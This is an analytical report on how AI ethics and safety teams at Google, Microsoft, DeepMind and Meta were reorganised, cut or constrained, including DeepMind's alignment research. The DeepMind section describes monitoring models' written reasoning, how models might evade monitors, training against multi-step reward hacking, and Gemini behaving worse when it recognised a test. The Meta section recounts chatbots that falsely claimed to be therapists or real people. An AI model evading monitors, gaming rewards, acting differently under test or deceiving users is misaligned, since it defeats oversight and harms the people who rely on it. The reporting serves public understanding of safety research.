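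The reporting line determines who that executive is. If the researchers belong to the product organisation, they have to persuade someone whose targets depend on the launch. A separate research division can protect them from that pressure, but product managers can then ignore them. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI division, described this weakness in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). He said that no product group had to ask his division for an ethics review, and that if the division failed to convince a group that ethics improved its product, "it's not like they stop making the product."

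Researchers who lose the argument inside the company can still tell customers, journalists and regulators about the fault by publishing their findings. A company that controls publication can prevent this.

A 2018 study by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist in Microsoft's research division, and Joy Buolamwini of MIT tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services, including Microsoft's own, were nearly perfect for white men and highly inaccurate for Black women. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Gebru had given her bosses little warning. A product manager questioned her about the study, but the company did not pursue the matter further. Microsoft kept its research division fairly separate from the business, and the lab promoted newspaper coverage of the study on its homepage.

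### Google's Ethical AI team

Gebru moved to Google in September 2018 to lead the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had founded it the year before. The team had about a dozen people and belonged to Google Brain. It was more independent than Google's other responsible AI groups, which had closer ties to the business.

The team won some of its arguments. One member spoke quietly to an engineer about Gmail's suggested replies, which assumed that engineers were men. This helped start a series of conversations, and Google changed the feature. The team also helped persuade Google to give up possible revenue by limiting its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon were selling much broader services. But Mitchell sometimes had to write code for safeguards herself because Google didn't regularly assign engineers to that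 work.

Google tightened its control of research publications in 2020. Employees told Reuters that a new review of "sensitive topics" began that June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

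One of those papers dealt with systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's. The draft included concerns that these systems could spread disinformation and produce unfair results. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide real challenges. In the published version, the authors wrote that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and they removed every reference to Google's products.

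### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper reviewed earlier research on large language models and had no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises four risks in the draft. Training the models uses a lot of energy, and the training data are too large to check properly for racist or abusive text. Work on the models also takes effort away from other kinds of AI, and their fluent writing can mislead readers. Google already used one such model, BERT, in its search engine.

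In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive above Gebru's manager, gave Gebru about a week to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of objections but had orders not to give her a copy.

Gebru replied on 1 December that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after a period to settle her team. She also emailed an internal list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity. Kacholia rejected the offer the next day and ended Gebru's employment at once, citing parts of that email. Google says that Gebru resigned, but she says she was fired.

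Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's email to the list and the reply that Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, sent to staff. Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, and that the authors had shared this one a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback. Gebru wrote that she had told public relations and policy staff about the project before she started writing, and that two months later they had sent her no comments. Both accounts could be true, since she could have announced the project early and sent the draft for review late.

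Dean's other complaint was that the draft ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned several such efforts and argued that they fell short. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference later accepted the paper. Missing citations are easy to add, so Dean's criticisms might justify a revision but hardly explain an order to withdraw.

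Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. Gebru blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship. She had repeatedly challenged managers over their treatment of women and Black employees, and one colleague called her behaviour "very far outside the norm". Google said managers gave her little explanation because they feared she would spread it around the company. Some employees suspected a turf war with other responsible AI teams. One employee who knew the review process said resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising.

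The order of events rules out part of Google's defence. Kacholia demanded the withdrawal before Gebru set her conditions or wrote to the list, so neither can explain the demand, though both help explain why her employment ended so quickly. The product conflict was probably a cause, but it's impossible to say how much it mattered compared with the older quarrels.

Mitchell's dismissal had less to do with research findings. After Gebru left, Mitchell used automated software to search her company email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, and in January 2021 Google locked her account. Google fired her on 19 February, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell's union had worried that the lockout was retaliation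 for her support of Gebru, according to Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. Both sides agree that she searched the files, and a company could fairly object to that whatever her reasons. The team had lost both its leaders in less than three months.

### What Google changed

Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, the day before it fired Mitchell. On the day of the dismissal, Dean announced that Google would streamline its process for publishing research and adopt new procedures for sensitive departures, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Google also tied vice presidents' pay partly to diversity goals. Dean apologised for handling Gebru's exit without enough sensitivity, but Google would not disclose what its internal inquiry had found.

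A Google source told Simonite that the new rules on papers would require more input from lawyers, product teams and other internal experts on research into sensitive or commercial topics. This might catch mistakes, and authors would at least learn of objections earlier. But Google would also be consulting the people with the most to lose from a critical paper before publishing it.

In May 2021 Croak said her team would double to 200 researchers, and that Alphabet's chief executive would increase the budget of a group that checks code and products for discrimination (Mickle, 2021, *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*). A year later Google would not give Tech Brew any figures for staff or funding. Alex Hanna, who had left the Ethical AI team that February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", though Croak said her teams were still growing. Hanna called the review of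 papers arbitrary because the outcome depended heavily on who reviewed the paper. Google declined to say whether it had changed the process.

Tulsee Doshi, head of product for the combined organisation, thought the merger had helped. She cited shared goals and better tools for producing model cards, the short public summaries of a model's strengths and limits that Mitchell and Gebru's team had invented. Meanwhile, Hanna and an engineer from the team, Dylan Baker, left to join Gebru's new research institute, and Bengio went to Apple. Baker objected that no budget increase would change who held power. "If they wanted to fire everybody tomorrow, they could", he said.

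### The Responsible Innovation group

Google also set up a team in 2018, called Responsible Innovation, to review products rather than publish research. The team checked projects against Google's AI Principles, the company's rules for developing and using AI. It worked in the compliance office of Google's global affairs division, outside the research and product groups. It carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard, according to OODA Loop's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*.

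In January 2024 the team's founder, Jen Gennai, suddenly left her post and Google split up the team. It had about 30 people, according to a fuller version of the same article, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Google moved 90% of them, about 27 people, to trust and safety, which fights abuse of its services, and left the rest in place. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Google called the move a sign of its commitment to responsible AI but wouldn't explain how it would handle the reviews in future. Some employees said nobody had told them either.

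A headcount would therefore have shown no cut. The change may have been harmless, since trust and safety staff were in the same division and know how people misuse products. But 500 reviews a year is about 17 per person on the team, and people with new duties may not have time for that many. Google moved its responsibility teams again in April 2024 and September 2026.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

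Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was much less separate from the business than Gebru had been in Microsoft's research division. It belonged to the group that built the company's AI services, and its job was to turn Microsoft's general principles into product design decisions. The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

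In 2022 Microsoft was preparing to put OpenAI's models into its products. One of the first was Bing Image Creator, which draws pictures from written descriptions. The team tested it and found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to distinguish from the artist's own work. The team wrote a memo proposing that Microsoft block the names of living artists and create a marketplace where artists could sell their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several test countries that October. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

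That same month Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. In a recorded meeting John Montgomery, the vice president responsible, said that pressure from the chief executive and chief technology officer was "very very high" to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he answered, "I don't think I will," and said the pressures were still the same. He denied that the team was going away and said it was "evolving", with more of its work moving into product teams. Most of the people who left the team transferred to other jobs at Microsoft.

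On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told the remaining members that Microsoft was closing the team. According to Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023), it was easy to see the closure as the removal of "bothersome friction" during a race with competitors.

Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and that its total investment in responsible AI work was rising. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people in that office and in product teams who were accountable for applying its principles. Platformer counted three groups still working on AI risks. Former members of the closed team objected that designers often didn't know how to apply the office's principles after reading them.

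Microsoft's statement did not include a headcount, and "accountable" could describe a full-time specialist or a product manager with a minor additional duty. The claim of growth may well be true, but it doesn't show how many specialists Microsoft employed in 2023. The size of its responsible AI staff in 2025 and 2026 is also unclear from the available evidence.

### Money, layoffs or priorities

Google and Microsoft could easily afford these tiny teams, since each company made tens of billions of dollars in profit every year during this period. If each member of Ethics and Society cost $500,000 a year, the last seven would have cost $3.5 million. Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion of revenue a year. At that rate, a one-month delay to a product that won one point would cost about $167 million in revenue, almost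 48 times the team's yearly cost.

General layoffs are a better explanation, at least for Microsoft, although the dates limit how much they can explain. Microsoft announced in January 2023 that it would cut about 10,000 jobs, and other technology companies were cutting jobs too, as Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* noted.

| Event | People affected | Job losses in the team | Reason the company gave |
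|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Ethical AI team loses its leaders, December 2020 to February 2021 | Two leaders of a team of about 12 | Both leaders | A resignation, then breaches of conduct and security rules |
| Microsoft shrinks Ethics and Society, October 2022 | A team that had peaked at about 30, cut to about seven | Few, since most people transferred | Speed, and moving the work into product teams |
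| Microsoft closes Ethics and Society, March 2023 | About seven | The remaining staff | Part of about 10,000 job cuts |
| Google breaks up Responsible Innovation, January 2024 | About 27 of 30 moved | None reported | A stronger form for the work, without details |

Only the March 2023 closure was part of a general layoff, and Microsoft had already moved most of the team by then. Montgomery had attributed that earlier cut to the hurry to release OpenAI's models and had not mentioned savings. This is reprioritisation risk at a company with plenty of money. The Google cases fit that description less well, because Gebru's and Mitchell's departures also involved disputes about conduct, and Google never fully explained why it split up Responsible Innovation.

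There is a reasonable case for Montgomery's plan to move people into product teams. The Ethics and Society team couldn't stop Bing Image Creator from launching, so dissolving it would not have made launches much faster. People who sit beside the engineers hear about a feature earlier and can change it before anyone has promised it to customers. Informal contact of this kind helped change Gmail's replies. Baker said that Google's separate research teams, by contrast, were under pressure to stick to research and leave products alone.

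An arrangement like this works best for faults that the product manager also wants to fix. If a fault is serious enough to justify canceling the product, the specialist has to tell the person who sets her pay, and she usually can't publish if she is overruled. The best test would be how often such specialists have delayed or stopped a launch, but neither company seems to have released those figures.

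Placing researchers on product teams suits long-horizon research even less. Bias specialists can keep working on bias there because it might harm the product's users, but interpretability researchers will probably spend their time on whatever the product needs next.

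## DeepMind's safety research under Alphabet

Google DeepMind has employed alignment researchers since at least 2017, and their work has continued through a merger, a product race and a change of leader. Over the same years, the lab lost most of the independence its founders had wanted. Its record is therefore evidence on whether long-term safety research needs an independent lab.

### From promised autonomy to a Google division

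DeepMind began as an investor-funded lab. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, paid $1.85 million for a quarter of it, and Google bought the company in 2014 for £400 million, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026).

DeepMind's founders wanted protection from their new owner, so in the year before the sale both sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. The agreement also gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly human ability across most tasks) that DeepMind might create. These terms were described by a person familiar with the deal to The Economist's magazine 1843, whose report 9to5Google summarised. The board's membership was secret, but all three founders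 were rumoured to be on it.

Even if the board worked exactly as described, it would give a research team little protection. Its reported power covers AGI, so it couldn't stop Google from cutting the team's budget or reassigning its staff before AGI exists. In practice, an internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews DeepMind's projects. Two executives, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, co-chair the council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

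DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for more legal autonomy. One of their ideas was a structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year without agreeing. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because Google was covering its large losses.

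In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. Google said the new unit would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Fortune (2023) called the merger Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and that Google then asked them to build products.

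On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google abolished the lab's separate title of chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, now runs it as a senior vice-president under Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. He is responsible for Gemini's development, the Gemini app and frontier research. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which published Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff, Hassabis called the lab "the AI engine room of Google", and neither man mentioned safety research.

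Three DeepMind engineers thought that losing the chief executive's post meant Google was partly absorbing the lab, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google disputed that power was shifting and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The August change was less abrupt than it looked. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times) reports that Kavukcuoglu had gradually taken over Gemini and had been Google's chief AI architect since the summer of 2025.

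### The alignment team's size and results

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team grew out of two earlier groups at DeepMind. In August 2024 the team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in under two years. It had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted, excluding staff who worked on the safety of current products. The team's next big update, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), gives no new headcount.

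In April 2025 the team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long research plan that focuses on people misusing AI and on AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists 30 authors for the plan, including Shane Legg, one of the lab's founders. Fifteen months later, after at least one change of models and priorities, Shah and Farquhar still recommended the plan as the best account of the team's overall approach.

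One of the team's more influential results concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Shah and Farquhar argue that a model planning something complicated and harmful would probably have to write part of the plan there, where a monitor could find it. A model needs written reasoning for hard problems, much as a person needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers but not to multiply 6 by 7. Many researchers had dismissed the chain of thought as a safety tool because models sometimes reach an answer in ways the text doesn't reveal, but Shah and Farquhar argue that this happens mostly on easy tasks.

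The team tested this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, and the results supported it. Shah and Farquhar acknowledge that although the relevant information must be in the text, people may not be able to understand it, so the team also measures how readable the reasoning is. It has also developed a way to assess new model designs that do more of their reasoning outside the text.

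A second result, called MONA, is a training method meant to stop a system from learning to cheat over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, credits an action with the rewards that come later:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

MONA credits the action at step t only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

r_t + a_t

The approval, a_t, reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. Suppose a coding agent writes a plan and then a program. Two plans look equally good, so the overseer gives each an approval of 0.7, but one contains a hidden trick that will let the program cheat its final test. The plan with the trick leads to a final reward of 1.0 and the other to 0.6, so ordinary training teaches the agent to prefer the trick. Under MONA both plans score 0.7, so the agent has no reason to prefer the trick, even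 though the overseer never noticed it. But the agent also gets no credit for good plans whose benefits the overseer can't foresee, so a company might lose some performance by using MONA.

The team has also kept up more theoretical work, including a method that few Google products would need soon. In one approach to supervising very capable AI, two systems debate while a weaker judge decides who is right. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones and hide the flaw among them. The team's answer, prover-estimator debate, lets the opponent assign a probability to each smaller claim. If the opponent gives each of 100 independent claims a 99% probability, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. The dishonest debater then has to identify an unreasonable probability, which its own confusing argument makes difficult.

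### What the team dropped, and why

The team cut back most clearly on sparse autoencoders, the second networks that interpretability researchers use to break a model's internal numbers into recurring patterns. They were the focus of the team's interpretability work in August 2024, but in 2025 the team moved most of its effort elsewhere.

| Line of research | Position in July 2026 | Reason the team gave for the change |
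|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Small part of the work | Mostly negative results on practical tasks |
| Debate between AI systems | Continuing, with recent experiments unpublished | No change |
| Theory of how agents form beliefs and goals | Continuing | No change |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | A priority since about 2024 | Google might soon need it |
| Conceptual methods for aligning superintelligence | More effort now goes into aligning Gemini | Progress on current models may carry over to later ones |

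DeepMind seems to have dropped sparse autoencoders for scientific reasons. Its researchers tried them on various tasks, found that they mostly didn't help, and published the failure in a paper whose title began "Negative Results". They also kept releasing sparse autoencoders for outsiders to use on Gemma, Google's family of open models. DeepMind would have had little reason to do either if it had been quietly closing an unprofitable project.

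The work that replaced them, however, is closer to Google's products. The interpretability researchers helped put probes into Gemini to catch misuse. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. The researchers also investigate suspicious behaviour by models, and in one case found that ambiguous instructions explained what had looked like an attempt at self-preservation.

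The shift in alignment work is harder to classify. The team used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities because working on them took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about future dangers. It now works closely with Gemini's developers, and Shah and Farquhar say it will "focus more on landing things in production". They give three reasons. Current models may be similar enough to the systems that later speed up AI research for solutions to carry over. Behaviors that models acquire now may persist in their successors. And if powerful AI arrives soon, a near-future Gemini could be the model that matters.

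These are serious scientific arguments, but they support what a company trying to catch up with its rivals would want anyway. The team's motives would be easier to judge if its interests and Google's diverged, for example if an alignment method made Gemini noticeably slower or less popular. Until then, some work that the team counts as preparation for future AI may be hard to distinguish from release safety work.

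### Tighter publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to Nolan, the new rules made it harder to publish valuable techniques and work that could expose product weaknesses. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Keeping valuable techniques from competitors is ordinary business practice. The restriction on product weaknesses is more worrying for safety research, because finding such weaknesses is part of that research. Six months is also a long time to hold back a paper about a fault in a current model, because Google may have replaced the model before anyone outside the company reads about the fault.

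The alignment team has still published findings that are unflattering to Google. It found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it took the test to be measuring strategic skill. The team also published work on which stages of Gemini's training produce its safety properties. But Shah and Farquhar say that most of the team's work on developing safeguards and most of its recent debate experiments are unpublished. Secrecy about safeguards may be sensible, since the details could help attackers. Outsiders can't see which papers the reviewers stopped, but the team appears to have kept much of its freedom to publish.

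Google was slower to publish safety information about a product that people were already using. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a kind of summary that Google's own Ethical AI team had invented, until mid-April. Google considered the first version experimental, but that is a weak excuse for the delay because the model was already public.

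### The Frontier Safety Framework

In 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards each level of ability requires. If a model could greatly help someone carry out a cyberattack, for instance, Google would need to protect it better against theft and misuse.

According to Shah and Farquhar, the second version explained the required safeguards much more clearly and made Google DeepMind the first company with a section on misalignment in such a framework. The third version added harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 added "Tracked Capability Levels", which impose lighter obligations for less severe risks. This lower tier could make managers pay attention to a risk sooner, but it could also let them avoid treating a risk as severe.

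The Future of Life Institute was more critical, listing Google DeepMind among the companies that had weakened or dropped promises to stop development if a model became too dangerous. Both assessments can be right, because a framework can become more detailed while its commitment to stop becomes weaker. The team's best evidence that the framework matters is that it led Google to start building safeguards well before it needed them. The early start was especially useful for the probes, which required changes to many parts of Google's systems.

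In 2024 DeepMind's alignment team did much of this work itself. Many teams across Google now share it, so the work could probably continue if any one team were lost. But the alignment researchers depend on colleagues they don't manage.

### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

In late August 2026, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had reviewed the internal email about the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the move was part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

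The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Most of this work is release safety and responsible AI. The figure of 90 often given for DeepMind's safety staff refers to this team rather than the alignment researchers, and the team has been outside the lab since September.

Some members feared they would lose independence and see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. If they saw less of that work, they might not know which dangers to test for. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused.

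Helen King, DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility, said the team would keep its remit, access, compute and headcount, and that Google would support publishing its work externally (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*). Her assurance covers most of what a safety team needs, but she does not seem to have said how long it would last. Refusing transfers also keeps the headcount at 90 on the day of the move, though the people who wanted to leave may find jobs elsewhere later. Google's Responsible Innovation team moved into global affairs in 2022, according to OODA Loop, and the company split it up within about two years.

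Google had made the opposite argument in April 2024. Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that responsible AI teams from Google Research were joining DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If that closeness helped them, moving testers away from the models now probably hinders their work. In 2026, Google said that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models and products. This explanation has some merit, because Google had moved other responsibility teams to its trust and safety group in 2024, and that group is part of global affairs.

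The move might make the testers harder to overrule. Kavukcuoglu can't replace them with Gemini engineers if they don't work for him, and a serious dispute would probably have to go to Pichai. But their new division has to persuade governments that Google's AI is safe, so a bad test result would be awkward there, as it would be in the unit that builds the models. The move therefore seems unlikely to make the team more independent.

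The separate alignment team appears to have stayed in DeepMind. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, a brief and not very reliable summary, says that safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security remained there. In September, Observer still described Legg as the leader of DeepMind's technical AGI safety teams. Google doesn't seem to have commented directly on the alignment team, but the two accounts are consistent. The September move therefore seems to have left long-horizon research in place, though it may have made testing new models harder.

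### Staff, compute and influence under pressure

At least three safety researchers left in the summer of 2026 and publicly explained why. Alex Turner, who wrote the 2025 research plan with 29 others, resigned in June over a Pentagon contract. Josh Engels left in August for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. He had enjoyed his work and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but thought the stakes required outside scrutiny, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. Another alignment researcher, Bilal Chughtai, announced his resignation on 14 September and called for companies to slow down, as DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reported. None of the three is reported to have blamed a shortage of money or chips, and Engels left before news of the responsibility team's move became public.

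If the alignment team had 50 members, three departures would be only 6% of it. But hiring across DeepMind has become harder. The data company Zeki estimates that the lab hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026, Nolan reports. A quarter of those who left over the past year went to Anthropic. Zeki doesn't count safety staff separately.

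The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures, had 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left the company. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors within a year, some to Gemini and others to different scientific projects. The alignment team's survival over the same period is some evidence of Google's support for it, since Google was clearly willing to move accomplished researchers when its priorities changed.

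Google hasn't published the alignment team's share of compute. Other researchers there have said that work useful to the next Gemini gets chips more easily. If so, the team's move towards Gemini may have helped it get compute, whatever the move's scientific merits.

The team influences how Google builds its models. Google uses the team's probes in Gemini, and its security staff have helped the team put monitors into Google's internal AI agents. The team also contributed to the risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. There is no public example of the team stopping or delaying a launch. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates in 2026, but the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed Google's neglect of coding, not a safety finding.

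The safety researchers have had much less say over how Google uses the models. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Before he resigned, Turner argued against the contract internally for months and tried to recruit Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, as an ally, but the contract went ahead.

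## Meta's Responsible AI team and its FAIR laboratory

Meta has never had an alignment group comparable to DeepMind's, so its record is mostly in other kinds of research. Between 2022 and 2025 it broke up two teams that looked for harm in its products and cut back FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), its laboratory for open-ended science. In 2026 it expanded safety work for the release of its new Muse models. Advertising paid for all of this research, so comparing the dates of these changes with Meta's financial results gives some idea of how well a parent company's profits protect research.

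### Two teams that looked for harm

Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018. About two dozen people, including engineers and ethics specialists, worked with users, academics and outside privacy experts to find problems in new products and product updates. In *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, Taylor (2022) reported that Meta had disbanded the team in September 2022. A year earlier, the vice president who founded it had explained in a blog post why she was optimistic about its work. Meta said it remained committed to the team's aims and that most members would move to other roles, but it did not guarantee everyone a job.

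A separate Responsible AI team began working in 2019 on harm from Meta's AI systems. In 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that the team had concentrated on bias while Facebook's leaders gave little support to work against misinformation, which might have reduced the time people spent on the site. Facebook executives disputed the article. In 2023 Business Insider reported that layoffs had left "a shell of a team", which had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could change anything.

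On 20 October 2023, Meta (2023) committed itself to responsible AI development in a submission to the British government's AI Safety Summit. A month later it split up its Responsible AI team. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) reported that most members went to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to develop products, and the rest went to AI infrastructure. Meta said the change would let it "better scale to meet our future needs". Its spokesman, Jon Carvill, added that the former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company, as IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* reported.

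Microsoft had given a similar explanation for moving its ethics specialists into product teams, and the same doubt applies to Meta's. Meta does not seem to have published the team's size before or after the split, so outsiders can't tell how many people kept doing the work.

Meta's chatbots have since caused the kind of harm that a responsible AI team exists to find, though nobody has shown that the old team would have caught it. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) describes bots on Meta's platform that claimed to be licensed therapists and made up licence numbers. Another bot, "Big Sis Billie", told a man with cognitive difficulties that it was a real person and proposed a meeting in New York. He died after a fall on his way there. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, who work for a privacy advocacy group, also criticise Meta's decision to use AI to assess the risks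 of new products.

### FAIR moves closer to the products

Facebook founded FAIR in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. LeCun kept his professorship at New York University, and his researchers published most of their work. They also gave away software, including PyTorch, which many of Meta's competitors now use to build models. This openness helped Facebook recruit scientists who might otherwise have stayed in universities.

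FAIR's researchers produced the first Llama language model in February 2023, but the new generative AI group took over its successors. The original Llama paper had 14 authors, only three of whom still worked at Meta by spring 2025, according to Business Insider. Some of the others had left to found the French start-up Mistral.

In May 2025 Meta reorganised its AI staff to release products faster. FAIR stayed separate, but one of its multimedia teams moved to the unit that built Llama, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. Meta cut no jobs in the reorganisation. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, left at the end of the month and later joined the AI company Cohere.

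Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed that spring, and Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the company's AI organisation. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. At the end of June, Zuckerberg put every AI team into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to McKay's *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’ with Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang*. Earlier that month, Fortune (2025) had asked whether LeCun would be sidelined.

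In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and from its AI product and infrastructure groups. It spared TBD Lab, the new group building its next models. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Meta encouraged those who lost their jobs to apply for others in the company. The Information reported the same month that Meta had added another internal review for FAIR's papers. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company, which works on AI that learns how the physical world behaves.

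FAIR still formally existed in April 2026, when Meta listed it in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as one of the places where the company develops and shares AI. Meta does not appear to have disclosed how many researchers remain. In little more than six months, the lab had lost its director, its founder, many of its staff and some of its freedom to publish.

Very little of this was a loss to safety research. FAIR was known for work on computer vision, translation, game-playing and language models, with some smaller projects such as watermarking AI-generated images. The informal survey of September 2025 counted five technical safety staff in all of Meta. Even if all five were among the 600 people who lost their jobs a month later, they would have been less than 1% of that group. LeCun argued that his preferred designs would be easier to control because engineers could build limits into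 the systems' goals. Work on these designs could count as long-term safety research under a generous definition, but FAIR pursued them mainly to make AI more capable.

FAIR's decline is better evidence of how Meta treats long-term research in general. A long-term safety group in the same laboratory would have had the same managers and faced the same cuts. FAIR had a famous founder and a decade of widely used work, but Meta still cut it after falling behind its rivals.

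### When research becomes evidence in court

Apart from any budget pressure, Meta's researchers who study user harm risk producing evidence for lawsuits against the company. Suppose a team surveys teenagers, finds that a feature makes some of them feel worse, and writes a report to persuade product managers to change it. The report stays in the company's files, and if a family later sues, its lawyers can demand a copy. They can use it to argue that Meta knew about the harm and carried on. Knowingly continuing a harm usually leads to larger penalties than causing one nobody had noticed.

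A company lawyer can therefore see even an inexpensive study as a liability, which might lead a rich company to discourage it. If a hypothetical study costs $1 million and has a 2% chance of adding $500 million to a future judgment, its expected legal cost is $10 million, ten times what the company spent on it. But a company that finds a fault and fixes it promptly can use the study in its own defence, and a court may punish deliberate ignorance.

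Meta learned about this danger in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents. They included research on how Instagram affected teenage girls' feelings about their bodies, and this research later helped states and families sue the company.

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a United States Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research into harm to children in virtual reality. Sattizahn said that during a study in Germany, Meta had told his team to erase evidence that adults had sexually propositioned a child. Meta called the allegations "nonsense" and said they relied on selectively leaked documents. It added that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including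 young people's safety.

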